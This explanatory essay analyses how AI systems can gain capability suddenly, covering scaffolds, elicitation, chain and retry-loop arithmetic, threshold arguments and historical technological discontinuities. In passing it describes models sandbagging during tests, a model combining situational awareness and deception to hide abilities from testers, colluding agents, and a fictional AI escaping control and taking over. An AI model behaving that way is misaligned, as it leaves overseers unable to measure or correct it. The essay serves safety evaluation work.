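# Preparing for Sudden Gains in AI Capability: Testing Whole Systems and Testing Their Parts

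## Models, systems and sudden gains

AI safety testing measures what an AI system can do and how it behaves, so that developers and governments can judge whether it should be released and which safeguards it needs. Many tests examine only the *model*, the trained network that turns an input into an output. But almost everyone uses models through products, in which ordinary software feeds the model its inputs and acts on its outputs. Such a product can do things that the model alone cannot.

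Suppose an office assistant has four parts: a model, a web browser, a password store and a retry loop. An employee asks it to move a Thursday flight to Friday. The model outputs an instruction to open the airline's site, and the browser opens it and returns the page's text. The model then outputs a request for the login, and the password store supplies it. The airline's site rejects the first form because the date is in the wrong format. The retry loop, perhaps twenty lines of code, sends the error message back to the model and calls it again, until the site shows a confirmation.

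The *scaffold* is everything in that story that surrounds the model: prompts, tools, memory, retry loops and sometimes other models. Some engineers call it a "harness". *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a scaffold as something that keeps the model fixed but calls it repeatedly, storing information between calls and using earlier answers to choose later queries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

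The *full system* is the model and scaffold together with the computing budget, access rights, users and surroundings in actual use. An office assistant that can only read a calendar and one that has the payroll login are different full systems, even if they run identical code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) traces this way of thinking to aircraft flight control and nuclear reactor control, where engineers assess whether the whole system keeps working despite human error or the failure of a single part.

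None of the assistant's four parts looks alarming alone. Browsers load pages, password stores look up passwords, and a retry loop is a trivial program. Together, they could follow an instruction on a malicious web page to log in to payroll, and keep trying after the first refusal. A developer can test the parts with little work and reuse most of the results when one part changes. Testing the whole system takes more work, and the developer has to repeat it for every new arrangement. The practical question is when developers can learn enough about the whole system by testing its parts.

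### Four meanings of "component"

The answer depends on what counts as a part. People in this debate use *component* to mean four things: a skill, a step in a task, the model without its scaffold, or one agent among several.

A skill is a general ability, such as reading a web form, that is useful in many tasks, while a step is one stage of a particular task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured progress on whole sequences of steps in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. It built two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps against a corporate network and one of 7 steps against an industrial control system. A sequence succeeds only if every step does, so a single weak step can be a *bottleneck*, a component that limits the whole. An assistant can sometimes work around a weak skill. If it reads web forms badly,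 for example, it might find the airline's email address and write a message instead, and the weakness would then matter very little. Arithmetic that works for steps can therefore mislead when applied to skills.

A scaffold changes which text reaches the model and what form its answers take, and this can change the results of safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that testing a model only through its direct interface mischaracterises its safety once it runs as an agent, a system that acts over many steps. Even switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions could reverse the ranking of models. More thorough skill tests on the bare model would not solve this problem.

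Under the last meaning, a whole assistant is only one part of the system. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, point out that agents working together can miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and that testing a model in isolation cannot assess this. They add that wide use of AI may produce a "collective capability" that nobody can predict from the model. Suppose a developer tests the office assistant on a complete flight change. Someone worried that developers test only bare models would count this as a test of the whole system. But if the airline has its own assistant and the two negotiate, the developer has tested only one of the two assistants involved.

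The parts may also belong to different companies. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) use "cascade" for interactions between technical and organisational components that compound along the supply chain. They want audits of the cascade to complement model tests, not replace them. That seems the right aim, but it is unclear who would run such an audit when one firm supplies the model, another the browser, and a third the password store.

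### Three events that look alike

A *sudden gain* is a rise in what a system can do that is large compared with the time people have to respond. The definition doesn't depend on the shape of the capability curve, so a sudden gain can be a break from the past trend, steady progress that crosses a threshold, or the late discovery of an ability the system already had.

On a graph, a break from trend is a point far above the line through the earlier points. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, measures the size of the gap in years of past progress. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) gives the example of a 2007 jump in the performance of chess programs, equal to a bit over five years of progress. For technology in general, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a break as "moderate" from ten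 years and "large" from a hundred.

The most discussed recent case in AI falls far short of that ten-year standard. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software against models with similar hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index, on which the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. But a hospital that needs a year to replace its old software has lost more than half of its time to prepare, so for the hospital the gain is sudden.

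Extending a trend line cannot predict a break from it, but people with other information can sometimes see one coming. Developers save *checkpoints*, versions of a model at different points in its training, and can test each of them. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, including one that no model had solved before. An earlier checkpoint had not completed both. The institute said it could not yet tell whether Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, and a single point above the line is rarely enough to tell.

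In a threshold crossing, the underlying ability improves smoothly, but the system goes abruptly from being unable to complete some dangerous task to being able to complete it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares the threshold to a gate and the actor's resources to a ladder. A state or criminal organisation already has much of its ladder, and AI adds rungs. The same smooth improvement may therefore get a state through the gate years before a novice. The gate is a real-world requirement, while a *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer or law requires stronger safeguards. The capability threshold helps only if people set it low enough to trigger before anyone reaches the gate.

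In principle this kind of gain is the easiest to forecast, provided that someone plots the right quantity and the trend holds. AISI's figures show how much the forecast depends on the trend. The institute estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from autumn 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. Eight-hour tasks are thirty times longer, or just under five doublings away. That would take about 23 months at the institute's February 2026 estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, and more than three years at its estimate from the previous November of one every eight months. Yet by May 2026 Mythos Preview was completing all six of the tasks in the suite that experts put at eight hours or more, every time. The calculation is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not sit exactly on the trend line and six tasks is a small sample. Still, a forecaster with the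 right quantity and the right threshold would have been wrong by more than a year. The same uncertainty applies to "emergent" abilities, which appear unexpectedly as models train, since an apparent break on one measure may be a smooth climb on another.

The third event is late discovery, in which an ability exists before anyone notices it and a change in testing reveals it. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, described a test of this sort in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI compared humans and AI systems at hacking a realistic environment. They found that, with a scaffold called ARTEMIS, the AI systems could perform at the level of security professionals. The newsletter calls abilities that have not yet been brought out in this way a "capability overhang".

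Whether such an ability was "there already" depends partly on what those words mean. A better prompt brings out what the network can already do, while a password store supplies something it never had. Both produce a *non-model gain*, an improvement that comes from something other than a better underlying model, such as a scaffold, more computing or special data. For a safety judgment, this distinction matters less than how easily others can get the ability. Goemans and colleagues observe that the instructions for building a scaffold spread freely once somebody has published them.

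Late discovery and a break from trend can look identical on a graph that shows scores by date of test. To separate them, testers can run the older models again with the new scaffold and plot every score by the model's release date. If the older points rise too, most of the jump was late discovery. Epoch AI ran into this problem with the search for software flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, which coincided with Mythos Preview. But the programme that distributed the model came with up to $100 million in credits, and a security startup claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided, so this does not prove that older models could have done the whole job. In curl, a heavily audited code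 library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Part of the spike probably reflects money and attention that arrived late. Better testing could have revealed that part in advance, but the published scores gave no reason to look for it.

### What a failed test can prove

How early people find an ability depends on how they test for it. A *capability evaluation* is a test with an input and a rule for grading the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, divides an evaluation into a task with defined criteria for success, several attempts (because outputs vary between runs), and a grader. The grader has to check the actual outcome, so if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

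For the office assistant, a *component test* would cover one skill or step in isolation, such as spotting the wrongly formatted date. An *end-to-end test* would require the system to complete the whole flight change, from the employee's request to the new reservation. Both scores depend on the prompt, tools and budget as well as the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim that omits these details "is really just a claim about a testing configuration."

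*Elicitation* means getting the best performance a model is capable of, through prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) or more computing power. It can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation affected results on certain agentic tasks far more than changing the model version did.

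A tester needs only one successful run to show that the assistant can break into payroll, but showing that it cannot would require trying every prompt, tool, scaffold and budget that anyone might use, which is impossible. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) therefore warns that failure in performance does not necessarily mean that the underlying competence is absent.

The clearest measurements of the problem come from varying the *inference budget*, the amount of computing a system may spend on one attempt. Testers often count it in tokens, which are pieces of text. AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised the budget step by step. Models solved about 8% of the tasks in the institute's narrow cyber suite only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed the 32-step corporate attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less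 than 30 million. A test that stopped at 2.5 million, the institute's standard cap for comparing models over time, would have recorded all of these as failures. If the score is still rising when a test ends, it is only a lower bound on what the system can do.

Too few attempts can mislead in the same way. Suppose the assistant succeeds at some harmful task in 5% of its attempts. Ten trials will all fail about 60% of the time, and the tester may well conclude that the assistant cannot do the task. An attacker whose retry loop makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, since a model that misreads the task in the same way every time gains nothing from repetition. Failures can also come from a faulty test. Anthropic advises engineers that if a leading model scores zero across a hundred trials, the task itself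 is most often broken. The model may also be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its ability during a test, potentially to avoid further scrutiny.

Successes also need careful interpretation. A model may have seen the questions in its training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that results from pre-release tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness. A success therefore shows an ability under test conditions, but not that a criminal could rely on it. This weakens the asymmetry between successes and failures but doesn't remove it.

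If a tester keeps raising the budget and the score stops rising, a failure becomes better evidence that the model cannot do the task, at least with that scaffold. AISI found this on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, where every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. More computing helped most where the agent could check its own work, for instance by running code. Testers can also narrow the claim they are testing. Goemans and colleagues describe developers moving from asking what a model is capable of to asking what an actor with given resources could get out of it in a given time. For the office assistant, this might mean asking whether a thief with one stolen account and a weekend could make it pay a false invoice. A team can test that and get a usable answer, although it may miss a method that somebody else will find. The answer also becomes outdated as token prices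 fall, because the thief can then pay for a budget that only a well-funded laboratory could afford at the time of the test.

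## How a whole can jump while its parts improve steadily

Suppose every part of the office assistant gets slightly better each month. The model misreads fewer web pages, the browser crashes less often, and the retry loop catches more errors. The assistant might improve just as gradually, or it might go from failing at almost every long errand to finishing most of them within a year or two. The outcome depends mainly on how the parts combine. They can form a chain in which every step has to work, one weak part can limit all the others, or each part can add its own contribution to the total. Real systems mix these arrangements, but each is simple enough to calculate, and the calculations explain much of the disagreement about sudden gains.

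### Chains, bottlenecks and sums

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and success at one step has no bearing on the next, the probability P that the whole chain succeeds is

P = p^n

AISI's simulated corporate attack has 32 steps. If a model completes each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 95% per step the figure is 19%, at 98% it is 52%, and at 99% it is 72.5%. A tester who looked only at single steps would see scores rise from 90% to 99%, which on most benchmarks looks like a small gain near the maximum, while the whole attack went from nearly always failing to succeeding almost three times in four.

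How fast that happens depends on how fast the steps improve. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a version of the chain to data from METR, which had found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Ord assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a human would take. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success, and a failure rate that halves every seven months would produce METR's trend.

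If a 32-step chain improves at that pace, it takes about 31 months to go from 10% to 90% success, because the failure rate per step has to fall from about 7% to 0.3%, or 4.4 halvings. If the failure rate halves every 4.7 months, to match AISI's February 2026 estimate for cyber tasks, the climb takes 21 months. A 64-step chain improves just as steeply, but one halving later. Success on a plain chain therefore rises quickly compared with the pace of legislation, but slowly compared with the pace of software development.

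When a task has a bottleneck, a system performs only as well as its weakest part. Suppose a task draws on four skills that score 90, 90, 90 and 30 out of 100. The whole scores 30, and raising the three strong skills to 99 changes nothing. Raising the weak one to 90 takes the whole to 90. But if the weak skill improves gradually, so does the whole. The whole jumps only when someone fixes the weak part quickly, usually by replacing it. A model that is bad at arithmetic might improve slowly for years, while a developer can give it a calculator in an afternoon. Earlier gains in the other skills, which end-to-end scores had not shown, then become usable at once. A sequence of steps that must all succeed behaves similarly. If 31 steps each work 99% of the time and one works 20% of the time, the sequence succeeds in 15% of attempts. Raising the weak step to 99% increases that to 72.5%.

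When a total is the sum of many parts, a jump in one part barely changes it. Suppose a company runs a hundred separate assistants that process invoices at the same rate. If one of them doubles its output, the total rises by 1%. If one breaks down, the total falls by 1% and the other 99 are unaffected.

### What a retry loop does to a chain

At a per-step reliability of 0.8, a 32-step chain succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If the scaffold can try each step up to three times, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Each step then succeeds 99.2% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 77% of the time.

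| Reliability of one try | 32 steps, one try each | 32 steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | under 0.01% | 12% |
| 0.70 | under 0.01% | 42% |
| 0.80 | 0.08% | 77% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 19% | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 72.5% | over 99.9% |

Retries raise the average number of model calls in a full run only from 32 to about 40, because a step with a 0.8 chance of success per try takes 1.24 tries on average. An operator who restarted the whole errand after each failure would need nearly 1,900 attempts to have the same chance of completing it.

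The loop also makes the climb more sudden. When the failure rate of a single try halves, the chance of three failures in a row falls to an eighth of what it was. To raise the 32-step chain's success rate from 10% to 90%, the failure rate of one try has to fall only from 41% to 15%. At Ord's pace of one halving every seven months, that takes about ten months instead of 31. People therefore have about a third of the time to respond, even though single tries improve no faster.

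Voting has a similar effect. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, sampled answers until one led by three votes, and made no errors. By their formula, each step is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), where p is the model's chance of getting a move right and k is the required lead, a single number that a developer can edit in the scaffold. If the model gets one move in a hundred wrong, the system would almost never finish the puzzle with a lead of two votes, but would finish it 34% of the time with a lead of three and 99% of the time with a lead of four.

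Few tasks are as convenient as this puzzle, where the prompt contained the winning strategy and the moves were all alike. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. Even on this puzzle, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than expected by chance. The team reduced this by discarding overlong and badly formatted answers, which tended to come from runs that had gone wrong.

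The 77% figure rests on three assumptions: the tries are independent, the loop detects every failure, and the step allows another try.

Suppose that the model always fails on the same 5% of steps, and that its average reliability on a single try is still 0.8. Three tries per step then raise the chain's success rate to only 17%, and no number of tries can raise it above 19%. Voting is limited in the same way. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a 2026 paper that models multi-agent systems, shows that as votes are added, the error rate approaches the share of problems on which a typical answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

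In practice, retries help much less than they would if each try were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) collects results from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. One coding agent solved 76.1% on the first try and 81.2% within three, where independent tries would have given 98.6%. Yang argues that the failed attempt stays in the text the model receives and contaminates the next one, and his formula reproduces the 81.2%. But he chose the formula's one free number to match that result, so the fit is weak evidence for his explanation. Two other agents that started afresh on each try also fell short. One solved 33.2% on the first try and 49.5% within five, where independent tries would have given 87%. Yang attributes this to some problems being harder than others, which could also account for much of the first agent's shortfall. The cause matters because clearing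 the text before a retry would prevent this contamination but would not help with a problem that is too hard.

Some designers assume that errors in separate model calls are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for reliable business systems, does so because each call uses a different random seed. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even different models make correlated errors, more so when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer, so calls to one model with different seeds probably do too.

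Detecting failures matters just as much. The 77% falls to 38% if the loop catches nine failures in ten, and to 2% if it catches half. It is easy to tell when code fails to compile, but a flight booked for the wrong Friday looks like a success. The loop can also mistake a success for a failure. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed while the tool reports an error. If the airline's site books the seat and then times out, the loop tries again, and the employee has two tickets. The paper's remedy is to check whether the action has already happened before repeating it.

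Finally, some steps limit retries. A payment goes out once, and a bank may lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If four of the 32 steps allow only one try, the chain's success rate falls from 77% to 33%. Defenders can make it harder for attackers to keep retrying, for instance with lockouts and alarms.

### Whether real agents behave like chains

The chain predicts how quickly the success rate should fall as tasks get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared the longest tasks that models complete half of the time with the longest they complete 80% of the time. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% tasks would be about three times shorter, but METR found them four to six times shorter. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew his assumption of a constant rate and accepted an analysis by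 Gus Hamilton in which every model's failure rate seemed to fall during a task. He also warned that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty for the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

That reading may be an illusion created by averaging, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original essay. Suppose half of all tasks have steps that succeed 99% of the time, and the other half have steps that succeed 90% of the time. The average success rate is 38% for 32-step tasks and 26% for 64-step tasks. If every step had the same chance of success, a 38% rate at 32 steps would fall to 14% at 64, so the agent appears to become more reliable as tasks get longer. But the failure rate per step is constant within each task. The average failure rate falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed by step 32, leaving mainly easy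 ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, and proposes running the same task twice. In the example, both runs of a 32-step task succeed 26% of the time, as often as one run of a 64-step task, which indicates a constant failure rate. Two successes would be less common than one success on a task twice as long if the rate fell during a task, and more common if it rose. Zhao found them more common for the five frontier models in METR's first data release, which suggests a rising failure rate. But the time a human needs may be only a loose measure of difficulty, which would produce the same result, and in METR's newer release the result depends on how the human times were obtained.

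A more direct approach is to build tasks of known length. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, did this with nine mostly small or older models and four kinds of artificial task. The chain's curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of the long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first error. In one task, Qwen2.5-72B had to follow a hidden trail by inspecting one point after another. It succeeded every time at two and four steps, 87% of the time at eight, and 13% of the time at sixteen. The chain would have predicted 76% at sixteen from the eight-step result. There were probably only about fifteen trials at each length, judging by the scores, and today's models are much stronger, but the case shows that a short test can predict a long run badly even when the steps are nearly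 identical.

### The threshold argument

According to the threshold argument, dangerous abilities are likely to arrive when steady improvement crosses a threshold. An AI that gained exactly one IQ point a day would still go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them in a fairly short period. In 2026, supporters used this argument to defend a story in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which a fictional AI called Sable acquires several dangerous abilities and takes over. The philosopher Will MacAskill, among others, had objected that progress in language models has been gradual, which makes sudden arrivals unlikely. But he allows that things could move very fast, over months to years, so part of the dispute is about what counts as sudden.

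Programming is the most recent of the argument's three examples. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7, AI coding agents were somewhat useful but produced cascading errors and did not speed up experienced developers. By November, with Claude Opus 4.5, many developers were handing over whole projects. Nothing suggests that the newer model was a radical departure. On this view, reliability rose steadily until it was high enough to make delegating worthwhile. That fits the chain well, but the example can't separate this explanation from a change in scaffold, because Claude Code, the tool that caused the excitement, is a scaffold that developers kept improving.

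The other examples come from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Engines improved for two centuries after 1700 while horses stayed in use, and then about 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The speed of that collapse depended on buyers as much as on engines, since farmers and hauliers switch when the cheaper option becomes obvious. Cars and tractors also ran on petrol engines, a different invention from the steam engine of 1700, so the change involved a new component as well as a threshold.

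Chess has the best data. Jones notes that chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year for forty years. In his account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also found roughly linear progress from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. This is probably the same jump that another AI Impacts page dates to 2007.

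The percentages overstate the change, though. Chess uses Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. A gain of 50 points a year adds up to 500 points in ten years. A player who starts 250 points ahead and ends 250 behind goes from an expected score of 81% to 19%. Going from 90% to 10% takes about 760 points, or about fifteen years at that rate.

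The 81% figure also applies only to the very best players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the top program passed the top human in 2006, when it was rated 2902 and Garry Kasparov 2851. Counting back at 50 points a year puts the best program at about 2600 in 2000. Kasparov would have expected to score 81% against it, but a grandmaster rated 2500 would have expected only 36%. Programs and humans were rated in separate pools, so the comparison is rough. Still, the crossing took a decade even for the champion, and anyone who plotted the ratings in the 1990s could have forecast it to within a few years.

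The threshold argument is right that a steadily improving ability can produce a much faster change in outcomes. But the argument alone doesn't establish how fast outcomes will change, which depends on how quickly the ability improves and how widely the task's demands vary. If every dangerous task needed the same level of skill, an AI would become able to do all of them on the same day. If the tasks need different levels of skill, it will become able to do them at different times, just as an improving chess program beats the weakest players years before the strongest.

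### The last piece and the missing gear

A related claim is that a danger can appear suddenly if it depends on several abilities at once. An AI that could copy itself out of its developer's control, design a virus, persuade people and do AI research might be able to take over, while an AI with only some of those abilities might not. Each ability could arrive gradually, and the danger would still appear when the AI gained the last one it needed. On this view, the abilities should also arrive close together, because they all depend on general ability.

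The effect is clearest when the parts are stages of a job. Suppose a research project has ten stages that each take a person one day, and software can do any stage a hundred times faster. Automating one stage cuts the project from ten days to about nine. With nine stages automated, the project takes a little over a day, nearly all of it spent on the one stage people still do. Automating that stage cuts the total to a tenth of a day, which is about eleven times faster. The last stage to be automated can have this effect even if it is neither difficult nor important.

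Supporters of the argument concede that the abilities may not arrive together, or in the same model, and that testers could then study each in isolation before the set was complete. They reply that a delay may not help much, because the other abilities keep improving while one lags, so the system is more formidable when the last ability arrives. They also suspect that there are dangerous abilities nobody is tracking, and admit they are unsure what anyone would do with a warning that, say, a model had become superhumanly persuasive.

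A bigger problem is the assumption that every piece is necessary. If a criminal group can persuade people or steal the model's files, the AI doesn't need those abilities, and the danger arrives earlier and in smaller steps. The last missing ability matters most when an AI acts entirely alone.

Combinations of abilities are still hard to test. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, gives the example of situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise its own circumstances) and deception. Each looks manageable alone, but a model with both could recognise a test and hide what it can do. Twenty abilities make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impossible.

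The missing-gear argument, as the wiki page *Missing gear for intelligence* defines it, is that the final part of AI development could be small and still cause a discontinuity, with no great conceptual breakthrough. Yudkowsky compares this to removing a few simple gears from a machine. The gears might be 2% of its mass, but the machine loses far more than 2% of its performance. The programmer Wei Dai argues from biology that John von Neumann's brain must have been built much like any professor's, so a few small design changes may separate a very good mind from an extraordinary one.

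Yudkowsky also raised an objection to the missing-gear argument. Evolution can't literally have left out a gear, because every ancestor had to be a working animal. The same is largely true of commercial AI. Each released model has to be useful, and thousands of engineers look for whatever holds it back. The gears they are most likely to find early are those that are easy to add and make an enormous difference. The argument is strongest for abilities that bring in no revenue along the way, because nobody has been searching there.

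### The case for smooth progress

However, a system with many parts can improve smoothly, because when many people improve the parts at the same time, the lucky and unlucky ones average out. An aircraft has thousands of components, and engineers work on them in parallel, so aircraft tend to improve smoothly. Suppose that in a given year each of a hundred equal parts improves by either nothing or 20%, with even odds. Any single part is unpredictable, but the total will nearly always gain between 8% and 12%.

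Its supporters acknowledge one weakness, which is that current AI models have few separately designed parts because their architectures are fairly uniform. But the models do have many settings to tune and run on many layers of hardware and software, and chips, at least, have improved steadily. Supporters add two explanations that do not depend on parts. Progress may follow the knowledge of researchers, who learn at a fairly constant rate. Or it may come from many small discoveries, with the big ones found early because more people were looking for them. Under any of these explanations, smooth progress can still be very fast.

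In a 2019 Overcoming Bias post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued more broadly that one small AI project is unlikely to leap ahead of the world because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He was responding to a report by Eric Drexler, who had proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translating, testing software, and learning new tasks. Each service is narrow, separate firms may supply them, and people can inspect what passes between them. In such a world, a service that suddenly improves is still only one among many.

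Critics replied that efficiency would push developers to merge the services. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that deep learning had repeatedly done better when one network learned a whole task than when engineers divided it into parts. He expected a single general agent to outperform the collection of services at most tasks once someone could build it. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't split into separable pieces, and that services needing similar abilities would be more efficient if merged. Peter McCluskey thought that in a project to cure cancer, human checks on each sub-goal might delay the work by hours or months, perhaps enough to tempt people to use a single agent.

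Hanson answered with the economics of firms. Companies make things themselves when the work needs tight coordination, and buy them when a contract is enough. Most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow into the few giants that Marx and Engels expected, and Hanson saw no reason why AI should be an exception.

Seven years later, each side was partly right. The scaffold around the office assistant is a set of replaceable services from different firms, much as Drexler imagined, but a single general model reads the forms, fills them in and decides what to do next, as Shah expected. Averaging smooths progress only when parts improve at different times and for different reasons. A 32-step chain with a 0.95 success rate per step succeeds 19% of the time. If a supplier improves one step to 0.99, the chain's success rate rises to 20%. If one model performs all 32 steps and a new version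 brings every step to 0.99, the chain's success rate rises to 72.5% on the day of the upgrade.

### Which measurements of parts remain useful

A system's performance can therefore jump when every part is necessary and either the parts improve together or someone suddenly replaces the weakest one, but it tends to improve smoothly when the parts' contributions add up or many separate parts improve at their own pace. Developers can often tell which case they are in because they know which steps use the same model and can disable a part to see whether the rest of the system works around it.

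A tester needs very precise component scores to predict how often a chain will succeed, whereas ordinary scores are enough for a sum. If a step fails once in a hundred trials, the usual 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A chain of 32 such steps could succeed anywhere from 17% to 99% of the time. Ten failures in a thousand trials narrow that range to between 55% and 86%. To predict how much a retry loop will add, the tester also needs to know what share of failures the scaffold detects and how often a step that has failed once fails again, and most benchmarks report neither.

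Where there is a bottleneck, testers can use the weak part's score to judge when the whole might improve, but not by how much. To estimate the size of the gain, they can supply the weak part by hand. The chain with 31 good steps and one that works 20% of the time succeeds in 15% of attempts. If a person does the bad step correctly each time, it succeeds in 73%, which is roughly what the system will do once somebody fixes that step.

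## How often technologies have jumped in the past

Chains and bottlenecks can make a whole system jump while its parts improve steadily, but nobody can work out from the arithmetic how often this happens. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched the history of technology for a base rate. If jumps had been common in ships, bridges and explosives, there would be more reason to expect one in AI.

### Counting progress in years

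The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took only five years, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. The researchers assumed that past progress had followed either a straight line or steady percentage growth, unless the data very clearly had another shape. They called a jump "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure remarkable.

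The researchers looked for examples of abrupt progress rather than choosing technologies at random. They collected about ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, acquaintances and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. Discover magazine reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They kept the cases for which they could find historical data, leaving 38 trends that ranged from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis.

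Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted ten events that robustly produced more than a century of progress at once. They include the first large Egyptian pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a 1987 superconductor, but not such famous inventions as penicillin and the cotton gin. Of another 53 events, five were robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years, and 48 were uncertain because the earlier trends were too short or noisy. The two AI trends she examined, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

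About a third of the trends had at least one large robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. This was more common than Grace had expected, though still not very common. Trends also tended to change speed when they jumped. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace checked this only quickly, but if it holds, a jump is a warning of further fast progress.

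### One ship, several answers

When the steamship *Great Eastern* entered the water in 1858, it had roughly six times the volume of its largest rival. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's largest warships. By an old measure of cargo capacity, these grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. At that rate, the navy would have needed 419 years to reach the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 tons. The ship was launched only three years after the last warship in the record, so it was 416 years ahead of the trend.

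The size of the jump depends on which period sets the past trend. Warships grew about twice as fast after 1804 as over the whole record, and at the later rate the jump shrinks to about 214 years. It almost disappears if past growth followed a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. A hyperbola fits the naval data well, but it implies ships of unlimited size by about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than eleven years ahead of the trend.

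| What is measured | Assumption about the past | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo capacity | Straight line since 1637 | about 1,790 years |
| Cargo capacity | Steady percentage growth since 1637 | 416 years |
| Cargo capacity | Steady percentage growth since 1804 | about 214 years |
| Cargo capacity | Hyperbola | 11 years |
| Weight | Steady percentage growth | 407 years |
| Length | None: years until a longer ship appeared | 41 years |

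The last figure comes from Nuño Sempere's independent study *Discontinuous Progress* and, unlike the others, measures how long everyone else took to catch up. Sempere also found that a record-breaking round-the-world flight in 1931 was equal to 11 years of progress measured in days saved, or 40 years measured in halvings of the journey time.

These numbers don't measure whether the ship was useful. As far as anyone can tell, its huge jump in size brought no jump in the business of moving people and goods. Its owners never filled the cargo holds, and its first American voyage brought in $120,000 when they had expected $700,000.

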